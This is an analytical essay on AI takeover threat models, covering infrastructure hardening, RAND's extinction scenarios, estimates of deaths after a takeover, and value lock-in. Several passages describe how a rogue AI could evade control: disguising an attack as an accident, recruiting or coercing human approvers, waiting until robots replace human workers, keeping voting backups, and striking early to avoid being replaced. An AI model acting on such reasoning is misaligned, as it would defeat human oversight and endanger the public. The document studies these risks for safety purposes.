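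For an accidental case, suppose several power companies use AI agents to buy electricity. The agents see prices rising, expect a shortage and buy extra, which raises prices further. Within minutes they have reserved all the spare power, and some cities are close to a blackout. A national circuit breaker, a Class 1 measure, suspends automated buying, and human operators go back to a fixed schedule. Restarting the agents unchanged would cause the same problem again, so engineers find the rule that made them copy each other, change it and restart them in a restricted mode. The engineers can reproduce the fault and test the repair because these agents aren't hiding.

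An adversarial AI might take advantage of this difference by making an attack look like the electricity accident, in which case people might reset the circuit breaker and give it another chance. Gruetzemacher's plan leaves out how people would detect an incident and confirm its cause, the question that divided the players in Robot Insurgency. He also acknowledges that no country could deal with a widely spread AI without either getting other countries' cooperation or violating their sovereignty.

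### Whether hardening could make recovery possible

Gruetzemacher hopes that stronger infrastructure could make recovery possible in some cases where it would otherwise be impossible. This hope builds on work by Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater, who argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. If so, defenses that relied on those limits wouldn't require people to outsmart it.

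Gruetzemacher wants robots to need regular approvals secured by digital keys. A 128-bit key, for example, has about 340 trillion trillion trillion possible values, and an AI making a billion billion guesses a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. He would also require two people to be present when a power station restarts after an emergency shutdown. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar approval scheme for AI chips, which would run only with a valid license. Axios notes that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate for the scheme to work.

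The calculation about keys covers only guessing. A superintelligence might find a faster way to break the encryption, or a flaw in the equipment that checks the key. Gruetzemacher's examples make the large assumption that systems secure now would remain secure against superintelligence.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to the RAND work, points out that hardening, if it worked, would also stop a terrorist, a government or an AI company from using an obedient superintelligence to seize power. It could make open models safe to release. Solving alignment wouldn't give this protection, because an aligned AI might do what a dangerous person wants.

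Hardening is meant to force an AI to rely on plans that could fail or give it away, such as persuading people. Suppose 200 people can authorize robots to keep running, and a rogue AI has persuaded, bribed or threatened four of them. If one person's approval is enough, the robots keep running. If the system requires approval from two people chosen at random, the chance that both are the AI's helpers is 0.03 percent. But a helper who sets the work schedule could put two helpers on the same shift. Such rules make a few helpers much less useful, but they wouldn't stop an AI with many helpers or a government on its side. A government relying on the AI to win a war might refuse to let anyone switch it off.

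If Narayanan and Kapoor are right to predict that AI won't be much better than people at getting others to act against their own interests, requiring several people to agree is a strong defense. Gruetzemacher also wants governments to monitor genetic engineering equipment, to make it harder for a helper to build a weapon for the AI.

An AI that runs essential services may not need secret helpers to keep it running, because people would depend on those services. A physical switch would still work, but officials might not dare to use it. Suppose investigators need three weeks with the networks off to remove an AI, but the country can supply food and medicine for only five days without them. People would have to restore the networks after five days, and the AI would return. If the country had a month's supplies and staff who could distribute them without computers, investigators could finish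 removing the AI.

Gruetzemacher treats this as a separate kind of resilience, which protects people from the harm caused by their own emergency measures. He thinks food is the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global disaster, although he says no government has acted on their findings. Officials who know the country can survive a shutdown are also more likely to order one in time.

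Gruetzemacher hopes that credible plans would deter an AI from attempting a takeover. An AI might instead wait, especially if people were becoming more dependent on it every year. But if its developers were about to replace it, it could lose its chance by waiting, and he expects that an AI in that position might take a serious risk.

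## RAND's test of whether an AI could kill every human

Vermeer's countermeasures are meant for an AI that threatens any kind of catastrophe. In another RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon asked whether an AI could kill every human. They counted only complete extinction, so a disaster that left even a few thousand survivors didn't count. They didn't ask whether an AI would try to cause extinction.

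The distinction matters because prominent warnings about AI describe different outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported two such warnings in September. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better alignment, and added that "most people could die". The extinction Hubinger warned of would require some way of killing everyone, but Christiano's warning could come true with billions of people still alive.

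In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explained the team's starting hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. The team then tried to disprove this by examining scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and climate change.

A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually repopulate the Earth. To reduce the survivors to 800, an AI would have to kill 99.9 percent of them. They would also be harder to reach than the people the disease killed, since many would have survived by living somewhere remote.

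### Nuclear war, disease and extreme heat

The nuclear scenario supported the hypothesis most clearly. An AI could cause a nuclear launch if governments let it take part in launch decisions, if it deceived the people who make them, or if it gained control of the weapons without permission. But the nine nuclear-armed countries have only a little over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, the explosions couldn't hit everyone, the fallout couldn't cover all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. RAND's team found "no plausible way" for an AI to cause extinction by this route, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

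A war between the United States and Russia could still kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked the sun, according to an estimate cited in *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review from the University of Cambridge. Another group of scientists expects much less smoke. Even under the higher estimate, close to three billion people could survive.

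Vermeer's team found disease harder to dismiss. They thought engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone they infected, but a disease would also have to reach everyone. If it killed everyone it infected but one person in 10,000 avoided infection, 800,000 people would survive. Some communities already have little contact with others, and many more would isolate themselves once they understood the danger. An AI would have to find these people while the workers who ran its power stations and data centers were also dying. The team couldn't tell whether extinction was likely in this scenario, but they couldn't rule it out.

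ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could wipe out humanity by itself. The available evidence does little to settle the risk from engineered diseases, and estimates differ widely. One analysis he cites calls the chance of extinction extremely low, while Ord puts it as high as 1 in 30 this century.

The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Vermeer thinks people could survive much faster warming from carbon dioxide, if necessary by moving to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. He says a few hundred million metric tons of them could make all of Earth uninhabitable. The RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat", though the researchers couldn't say how an AI would help bring it about.

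The world makes more plastic than that every year, but plastics companies don't have to hide their factories. An AI making 300 million tons over ten years would have to hide 30 million tons a year from international monitors.

An AI could also combine several methods, so no single one would have to kill everyone. If two disasters each spared one person in 10,000 at random, only about 80 people would survive both. In practice, the same remote communities might well escape both, leaving many more survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers extinction "a very high bar" even when several disasters happen together.

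### What the AI would need

Vermeer concluded that an attempt at extinction would fail unless the AI had all of the following:

1. The goal of causing human extinction.
2. Control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
4. The ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

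He thinks somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The first requirement may be too strict. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes an AI that is indifferent to human survival and causes extinction by altering the environment on a huge scale for its own purposes, much as Sable's industry might. Vermeer says none of his scenarios could happen by accident. That is reasonable when people run the factories, because they would have no reason to make so much of a dangerous gas, but an AI in charge of world industry might have one.

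The fourth requirement could give people the most warning. Like Sable, an AI would need human workers until robots could run power grids, mines and factories, and people would almost certainly notice robots doing that work. But they might not be alarmed, because companies would have a strong profit motive to build such robots and most people would probably see them as economic progress. The AI would also need to maintain itself only long enough to outlast the last human survivors.

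Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) listed abilities that AI would still need to improve greatly, including long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. It cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that existing systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. Even the agents that attacked Hugging Face depended entirely on computers and electricity that people supplied.

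### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The Existential Risk Observatory called RAND's conclusion "vastly overconfident". It objected that Vermeer's team had studied three known dangers without explaining why a superintelligence would limit itself to them. ÓhÉigeartaigh supports part of this objection in his review. He thinks technologies that nobody has developed yet are plausibly the greatest direct risk of human extinction.

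The Observatory also thought the team had imagined the events in the wrong order. People who seize power rarely do it by killing everyone they want to rule. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, by the Observatory's figure. That is about one in every 8,000 Dutch people. An AI might likewise take power first, using threats, propaganda and paid helpers, and decide later whether to kill anyone else.

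By then the AI would face no deadline and no organized resistance, so even a very slow method could work, and it would not need a weapon that could kill everyone at once. If the human population shrank by 2 percent a year, fewer than 1,000 people would be left after 800 years.

The Rotterdam comparison is weaker if people know that the AI means to kill them even if they surrender. They would have much less reason to give up than the Dutch, who could expect most of their population to survive a surrender.

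One reader answered that a critic of the study should name a workable route to extinction. The reader argued that even a rogue AI would have only limited tools, and that taking control wouldn't make it any easier to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons. The reader also accused the Observatory of changing the question, since RAND had deliberately studied extinction and not loss of control. The Observatory replied that a ruler can order some people to make weapons or kill others, and that past genocides needed little technology.

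This route to extinction begins after a successful takeover, so it doesn't show that an AI could take over. A reader can fairly demand a workable method from anyone who claims that extinction is likely. But that demand is a poor test of whether extinction is possible, because a method may be possible before anyone can describe it, as nuclear weapons were in 1850. A critic who did know a workable method would also have a good reason not to publish it.

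A takeover would make most of RAND's requirements easier to meet. An AI already in power would control factories and weapons and would have less need to hide. It could also make people maintain its machines until robots could do that work.

Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and invest in AI safety research. These measures would make it harder for either humans or AI to cause extinction. But the study gives little support to his case against a halt, because it doesn't assess the chance of a takeover that leaves people alive and powerless. The Observatory considers loss of control the most important danger.

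### How people might survive and rebuild

ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that to cause human extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where humans live and leave the few survivors unable to support themselves or have children. No disaster in recorded history has come close. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed 1 to 5 percent of the world's population. One study used the long survival of humans and their extinct relatives to estimate the chance of extinction from natural causes at less than 1 in 870,000 per year. But nearly all of them lived without power grids or global trade, and they never faced an intelligent opponent trying to kill them all.

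The researcher Luisa Rodriguez examined whether humanity would die out within about a generation of a disaster that destroyed civilization. The scenarios in the second and third rows of the table also include serious damage to infrastructure and the climate.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Rodriguez's judgment of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Very unlikely |
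| 99.99% | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% | 80,000 | Probably below a 50 percent chance |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | Probably above a 50 percent chance |

Survivors could live at first on the food left in shops and warehouses. In the mildest case, Rodriguez expects the food to last one to ten years, long enough for many people to learn to farm, fish or hunt. Others already know how to farm, since one to two billion people live by subsistence farming.

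Local knowledge could matter more for survival than strength or equipment. More than 100 well-supplied European explorers on the Franklin expedition died after becoming stranded in the Arctic, where the Inuit had hunted for thousands of years. The people most likely to survive a global collapse may therefore be some of those who depend least on modern technology.

Survivors would also be less likely to all die out if they lived in many separate groups, because a drought that destroyed one group would leave most of the others unharmed. Suppose eight million people live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are unrelated, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000.

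Rodriguez estimates that 100 to 1,000 people could have enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, and even a smaller group might manage it. The world's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, though they have higher rates of some inherited diseases.

Rebuilding civilization would take much longer than securing the survival of the species. In *How long until recovery after collapse*, Florian Jehn adds up how long the main steps took in the past. People needed roughly 2,000 years to establish farming, another 2,500 to develop complex societies and about 500 more to industrialize, for a total of 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Survivors who still had books, tools and seeds might skip some of these steps.

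Archaeological evidence shows that most early populations recovered from a decline within 100 to 500 years. Those that had suffered frequent declines tended to recover faster, so the modern world, which has little experience of collapse, might recover more slowly. Jehn is least sure that survivors could industrialize again. The Industrial Revolution arguably started only once, in Britain, and people have since used up much of the easily accessible coal and metal. 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* adds that very little research exists on survival after a collapse, so the hopeful conclusions could be mistaken.

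Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a long collapse isn't necessarily permanent. Even a recovery that took 5,000 years would count as a recovery. To show that the loss was permanent, someone would have to explain why people could never rebuild. One reason could be that a hostile AI was still active.

### If the AI is still active

Rodriguez's estimates leave out any second catastrophe, which a hostile AI might cause deliberately. The AI could also remove the protection of living in separate groups. In the example with 800 groups, if there is a 30 percent chance that an AI can find and destroy all of them, the chance of extinction is at least 30 percent instead of 1 in 3,000. Adding more groups of the same kind can't bring it below 30 percent.

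Hiding would make people safer from the AI but would slow their recovery. Groups of a few dozen people need contact with others to stay healthy over many generations, and they need to trade for tools and seeds. Travel, radio signals and large fields would help the AI find them.

Even if the AI left the survivors alone, it might keep the land, mines and power stations they needed. After Europeans arrived in the Americas, epidemics killed about 90 percent of the indigenous population, according to an estimate ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. Many peoples survived and their numbers eventually grew again, but the colonists stayed, took most of the land and governed it.

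Sienicki and Sienicki therefore use separate probabilities for human survival, the recovery of civilization and the preservation of human influence. Suppose that after an AI disaster humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving but only a 30 percent chance of keeping or regaining influence over its future. Then *Q*, the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome, can't be higher than 30 percent, and evidence that humans are hard to exterminate would barely change it.

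The survivors' prospects would depend heavily on whether the AI could maintain itself. If it still needed human workers, a disaster that killed most of them would probably shut it down. The survivors could then rebuild without interference, as long as nobody restarted a stored copy. If the AI could run its own power stations and factories, it could go on expanding while the survivors were still learning to farm.

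## What would happen to people after a takeover, and whether it could be reversed

If an AI could take power without killing most people, it might leave billions of them alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expects about half of the people now living to die if misaligned AI systems take over, and he puts the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25 percent. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

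Greenblatt's 50 percent is an average across possible takeovers. He estimates that everyone dies in a quarter of them and that about 35 percent of people die on average in the rest, which adds 26 percentage points to the first 25. He considers only takeovers in which AI systems seize effectively all power, and he counts extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years. He also counts as deaths cases in which an AI alters people's minds against their will so thoroughly that they become someone else.

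### Three causes of death

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | A large share of people die in 25% of takeovers | 15% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people die on average, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | 5%, on the same condition |
| Deliberate killing | Many people die in 8% of takeovers | 4% |

An AI could kill people through industrial expansion even if it wasn't hostile to them. It might build power stations, factories and computers until their heat boiled the oceans, or take apart the land and everything living on it for materials.

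A takeover could be deadly because killing people might help the AI win or remove a population that still threatened it afterwards. Greenblatt thinks a weaker AI might kill more people than a stronger one, because it would find it harder to be sure of winning without killing them. Earlier failed attempts could also kill many people. But an AI might spare people to keep human allies for as long as it needed them.

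Greenblatt gives deliberate killing the least weight. An AI might acquire strange goals about humans because humans feature so heavily in its training, but he expects that after reflecting on its goals, it would probably not care so specifically about the people who happen to be alive.

### Whether an AI would pay to keep people alive

Greenblatt thinks everyone would die if an AI with all the power had no reason to keep humans alive. He hopes a very small reason would be enough, because keeping people alive would take so few resources. Protecting them would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month. An AI that went on to use the resources of many galaxies would lose well under a billionth of those resources.

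He gives an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a slight motive isn't enough. A slight motive would therefore save people from the expansion in about 68 percent of takeovers. It might not be enough if even a month's delay mattered to the AI, or if several AI systems were racing each other and couldn't agree to slow down. An AI might also never get around to protecting people, just as human organizations rarely manage to do small, cheap things unrelated to their main work.

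An AI might spare humans because of its own preferences or because of someone else's. For example, it might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for having spared humans. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, in which parties who never communicate each do what the other would want because they predict that the other is doing the same. Both possibilities require that powerful beings elsewhere care about human survival and that the AI cares about what they can offer.

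Even if a slight motive to spare people kept them alive, it might not save much else. The AI could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. A slight motive also wouldn't do much to prevent deaths during the takeover, when sparing people might make the AI lose. A much stronger motive would help more, and Greenblatt gives a 30 percent chance that the AI would be willing to spend more than a thousandth of its resources on sparing people.

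One reader of the notes accepted the argument's structure but put the chance of even slight concern no higher than 10 to 15 percent. If the rest of the calculation stays the same, slight concern would save people in only about one takeover in ten.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that keeping people alive would take few resources. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on their book's website, they point out that keeping a pile of forty-one stones in your house would also take little effort, and you almost certainly don't do it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. They expect an AI to provide that power only if it prefers living humans, or something that follows from having them, to everything else it could do with the power.

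They also argue that an AI wouldn't leave Earth alone and use only the rest of the solar system. It would start on Earth, where the oceans are the nearest coolant and the ground is the nearest building material. Working around Earth would take time, and more galaxies would move out of reach during the delay as the universe expands. If the AI then surrounded the sun with solar collectors, Earth would get sunlight only if the AI deliberately left a gap.

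Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares expecting a superintelligence to leave Earth that light to asking the French businessman Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay. Yudkowsky also doesn't expect an AI with modest wants to save humanity. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

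The Arnault comparison answers people who think the size of the solar system makes everyone safe, but it doesn't answer Greenblatt, who already assumes that an AI with no motive to keep people alive would let them die. The disagreement with Greenblatt is about how likely an AI is to have a small motive to keep people alive, and whether that motive would affect what it does.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that an AI that cares slightly about humans might still not set aside even a tiny share of its resources for them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the grocery money on apples. Similarly, a billionth of the reachable universe might still be a whole galaxy, and the AI might prefer to use that galaxy for something else. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant caring enough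 to give up that much. He thinks this kind of caring is fairly natural, since even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. Another participant thought such restraint was a human habit that superintelligence was unlikely to share.

Greenblatt's definition resolves the objection but makes his 85 percent estimate harder to support. Current AI systems often speak kindly about people, but an AI could do that whether or not it would give up a galaxy for them, and nobody has a way to test this by offering it one.

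Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI could care about humans in the wrong way. People who love nature might still remove its parasites if they could, and an AI that liked humans might likewise alter them to suit itself. It might govern them forever by the values of the 2020s, or grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* they write that they "mostly" expect superintelligence to kill everyone, and allow that it might keep some record of people, such as preserved brains.

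### Levin's two clusters

John Clark Levin, who replied to Greenblatt's notes, expects either few deaths or almost total death. Levin's figures cover all the ways superintelligence might turn out, including those without a takeover:

- a 63 percent chance that it kills less than 1 percent of people;
- an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent;
- a 29 percent chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant living powerless in conditions like a zoo's.

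If there is a takeover, Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die on average. That figure follows if every takeover falls into the two deadlier groups and takeovers in the middle group kill half of humanity, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is about 89 percent. But a takeover might also kill hardly anyone. If such takeovers made up ten of the remaining 63 percentage points, the average would fall to 70 percent, but the lower death toll would not give survivors any more power.

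Levin's main argument is that humans would fight back. People who saw the oceans starting to boil wouldn't wait to find out whether the AI had built them a shelter. Either they would defeat the AI before it became too strong, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. For billions to die by accident while the rest survived, the AI would have to care about humans just enough to tolerate a resistance movement, but too little to avoid killing billions.

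Defenses can also fail all at once. In a pandemic, hospitals keep deaths low until they are full, and then deaths jump. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy, but massacres follow if it loses. Levin adds that weapons tend to become more destructive than they need to be. Within a few decades of Hiroshima, countries had enough weapons to destroy a city center tens of thousands of times over, and an AI that kept growing stronger might soon have far more killing power than it needed.

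Levin compares the middle outcomes to plane crashes. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the passengers. But humans are spread across every continent rather than sharing one cabin, which is why RAND's researchers found extinction so hard to bring about. The epidemics that devastated the indigenous peoples of the Americas belong in Levin's middle group. The Netherlands in 1940 is a partial counterexample to the argument about resistance. Its army surrendered after the country had lost a tiny share of its people, but its government continued the war from exile.

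Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate as calmly as Greenblatt imagines. Levin says that current systems that defy people have usually slipped into a deluded or malicious persona, and that a future system might kill people even if doing so badly damaged its own interests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't fit this description well, since they planned together and divided up the work.

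Greenblatt and Levin both think their disagreement should hardly affect what anyone does now. Greenblatt notes that humans would be disempowered even if the takeover killed nobody.

### What a selfish AI would gain by letting people live

The economist Henry Thompson argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) that an AI might spare people even if it doesn't care about them. Thompson models a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which humans own, and can either buy it or steal it. Thompson then removes humanity's bargaining power one step at a time.

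1. **Humans can punish the AI.** They could fine it, or limit its electricity and computing power. If this would cost them less than letting the theft go, the AI expects to be punished and buys the zinc.
2. **Humans can't punish it, but they can leave.** Several equally strong AI systems control different areas. If one of them takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival's area, so a patient AI takes less and keeps them as a source of income.
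3. **Nobody can leave.** One AI controls everyone, or the AI systems cooperate. A patient AI still doesn't take everything, because people with nothing left have no reason to produce more. It taxes them instead.
4. **The AI has only one chance to take anything.** Humans produce just enough to live on, so there is little to steal. An AI that is patient enough pays in advance for zinc that people haven't made yet. Otherwise it ignores them.

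The third step depends on whether the AI gains more by taxing people every year or by taking everything now. Let *S* be what it gains this year by taking everything, *s* what it can take each year afterwards, and *T* a year's tax. Let *δ* be the value it places on a unit of income next year, relative to a unit this year. The AI does at least as well by taxing when *δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*. If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, *δ* has to be at least two thirds. At a *δ* of 0.9, taxing every year is worth 400 to the AI today, and taking everything is worth 190. At 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and taking everything is worth 110.

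Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it wouldn't die of old age and nearly all of its existence would lie in the future.

The result depends heavily on *s* being small. In the model, an AI that has robbed people gets little from them afterwards because they stop working. But an AI with robots could take the zinc mine and run it. Suppose this yields 60 a year. Stealing then brings in 100 at once and 60 every year after, compared with 40 a year from taxes, so stealing is the better choice however patient the AI is. At a *δ* of 0.9, stealing is worth 640 and taxing 400. A patient AI would therefore have a strong reason to invest in replacing the people it taxes.

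Thompson answers that even an AI that was better than people at everything might leave mining to people and spend its computing power on harder problems. This is the principle of comparative advantage. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make them, and Sylvania, which is slower at both, needs 50. If Sylvania makes only hot dogs and trades some for Freedonia's buns, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45, so both gain.

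Comparative advantage assumes that both trading partners continue to exist. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some work after cars arrived, but owners sent many of them to slaughter because their work was worth less than the hay they ate. An AI would likewise have to decide whether human work was worth the land, food and sunlight that people use. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that the theory predicts gains for both sides only under certain conditions, and a superintelligence that can take what it wants doesn't have to trade.

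Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them by accident, for instance through pollution. Humans might then pay it to do less damage, and they would offer more if the damage were worse. But this would work only if they owned something that the self-sufficient AI wanted and couldn't take.

Some researchers have proposed making AI systems safer by training them to care only about the short term, but Thompson warns that this could make a powerful AI more inclined to plunder. Greenblatt argues that an impatient AI would gain less from a takeover that took years and would be more willing to accept a deal with humans. Short-sightedness could therefore make a takeover less likely, but more brutal if it happened.

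The model is most convincing for a period in which AI is stronger than any government but still needs human workers. Even then, it implies only that people would survive. Thompson says the model also covers slavery, with the AI as a rational slave owner that provides food, health care and schooling as long as they raise output. People would have permanently lost their influence, and an AI that profited from them would have a good reason to keep them from regaining it.

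### How an AI could preserve its rule

Human rulers who lived off their subjects eventually lost power. But Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence could preserve a detailed set of goals perfectly, and that institutions built on it could pursue those goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. A digital mind is stored information, so its owner can copy it exactly, keep backups and check later versions against them.

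In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* (2025), MacAskill describes how AI might keep an institution's goals from changing. Decision-makers write a constitution, train an AI to enforce it and give it the power to do so. They store copies of the AI in many places so that no single accident can destroy them all. Whenever later systems learn or change, the decision-makers reload the original to check that those systems still have the old goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to rule on what the American Constitution means. He is writing about institutions that people set up on purpose, but a misaligned AI in power could protect its own goals in the same way.

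Copies make a regime more durable because they can correct each other. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of developing a fault in any year, and the copies vote once a year and replace any that disagree with the majority. With a single copy, the regime would probably fail within a century. With five, the chance that most of them are faulty in the same year is about 1 in 100,000. With 21, it is about 1 in 30 million billion, and the regime would very likely last a million years.

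Voting among copies works only if their faults are unrelated. A flaw in the original would be in every copy, and an attacker who knew how to break one could break them all. Voting also protects an AI only while it stays the same. If it improves itself or builds better successors, someone has to check that the new systems share its goals, and the old version may not be clever enough to tell. OpenBrain has this problem with Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, and Sable has it with smarter versions of itself.

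To build a successor that shared its goals, a misaligned AI would have to solve the alignment problem that its makers had failed to solve. It might succeed, since it would know more than they did and would no longer be racing anyone. Until then, it would have to choose between staying as it was and risking a successor with other goals.

### What has ended human tyrannies

Several things have ended tyrannies in the past, and some of them could still work against an AI.

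| What ended the regime | Example | Under AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler died | Spain became a democracy within a few years of Francisco Franco's death in 1975 | Backups remove this possibility |
| Soldiers, officials or workers stopped obeying | The Romanian army changed sides in the revolution of 1989 | Possible while the AI needs people; later, only other AI systems could refuse |
| An outside power invaded | Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979 | No other country would be left, but a rival AI might be |
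| New technology or ideas weakened old powers | Printing helped the Reformation spread across Europe | Less likely as the AI runs out of things to invent |

MacAskill also expects rulers with advanced AI to make fewer mistakes, because they could forecast the results of their decisions much better. New generations have been a source of change because children never fully share their parents' values, but that might end if a regime designs its successors, since it can choose their values.

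Humans' best chance of reversing a takeover is to refuse to obey. The fourth step of Thompson's model is in effect a general strike, which could bring down an AI that depended on human workers for its electricity. That dependence would also give the AI a selfish reason to keep people alive. Once robots could do the work, people would lose both that protection and the power to strike.

An AI that planned ahead would therefore try to wait until it could manage without people, as Sable does. If the threat of being replaced forced it to act earlier, its takeover would be the easiest kind to undo.

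Rival AI systems could bring a regime down. One reader suggested to MacAskill that several undying institutions with conflicting values might either fight until one had wiped out the others or keep evolving as living things do. MacAskill thinks it might become permanently easier to defend territory than to attack it, especially among widely separated stars. In that case, each ruler could keep what it had. If he is wrong, no regime would last forever.

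The economist Robin Hanson makes a related objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He expects any power that dominated Earth's civilization to meet competing alien civilizations in roughly a billion years, so he doesn't think "forever" is at issue. But a billion years is more than 3,000 times as long as our species has existed, and aliens who defeated the AI would have no particular reason to give Earth back to humans.

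Humans could lose power permanently even if no AI regime lasted forever. The first AI in power might lose to a rival, and that rival to its own successor, without any of them returning power to people. The loss would be permanent as long as humans never won one of these contests. That is more plausible than a single regime lasting a trillion years, because every contender would by then be far stronger than humans. The same reasoning applies if people handed over their power gradually instead of losing it in an attack.

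An AI might also give power back by choice. Greenblatt's estimate of a 30 percent chance of a strong motive leaves some room for this, but an AI could want to keep people alive without wanting to let them govern. It could devote a thousandth of its resources to human comfort and still refuse to let anyone switch it off, much like the robots in "With Folded Hands".

Fewer deaths don't by themselves make a takeover reversible. Greenblatt estimates a 25 percent chance that a takeover would cause human extinction, so 75 of every 100 takeovers would leave survivors. If those survivors had a 10 percent chance of ever regaining power, people would reverse 7.5 of every 100 takeovers. Lowering the chance of extinction to 5 percent would raise that number to 9.5. Leaving it at 25 percent but raising the survivors' chance of regaining power to 30 percent would raise the number to 22.5.

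## Gradual disempowerment, a loss with no event to contain

As long as an AI regime needed human workers, people could bring it down by refusing to work. But they could lose that power without any AI attacking them, if companies and governments replaced them one job at a time with machines that did the work better. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could permanently disempower humanity even if no AI sought power and AI improved only in small steps.

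### Why institutions serve people

Economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want, though far from all of it. Kulveit and colleagues think this is partly because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people for nearly all of their work and thinking. A government that let everyone starve would soon have no workers, taxpayers or soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

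In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP, the economy's total output, goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, which most of them earn by working. If AI did the work, most people would have less to spend, and businesses would have less reason to make what people need. Data centers might also outbid people for land and energy.

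Culture has depended on people too. A movement that ruined its followers eventually ran out of people to spread it, which limited the harm it could do. AI could keep spreading its ideas after the followers were gone. A small early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, where they became training data for later models, and even other companies' models could easily adopt the persona.

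People could try to use one of these institutions to correct another, for instance by electing a government that protects jobs. But companies that profit from replacing workers could use those profits to sway both governments and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

Suppose a democracy collects 80 percent of its revenue by taxing people's wages and spending. If half the taxpayers refused to pay, the government would lose 40 percent of its revenue and would have to negotiate. Twenty years later, AI companies do most of the work and pay most of the tax, and the people's share of revenue has fallen to 10 percent. The same protest would now cost the government 5 percent of its revenue.

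The government may still treat people well, but it has one reason fewer to do so. Later changes make the process harder to reverse.

| Change | What people lose | What it would take to go back |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies pay most of the tax | The power to withhold revenue | Accepting a poorer country while former workers return to their jobs |
| Most people live on government payments | An income the government can't stop | Voting to restrict the companies that fund those payments |
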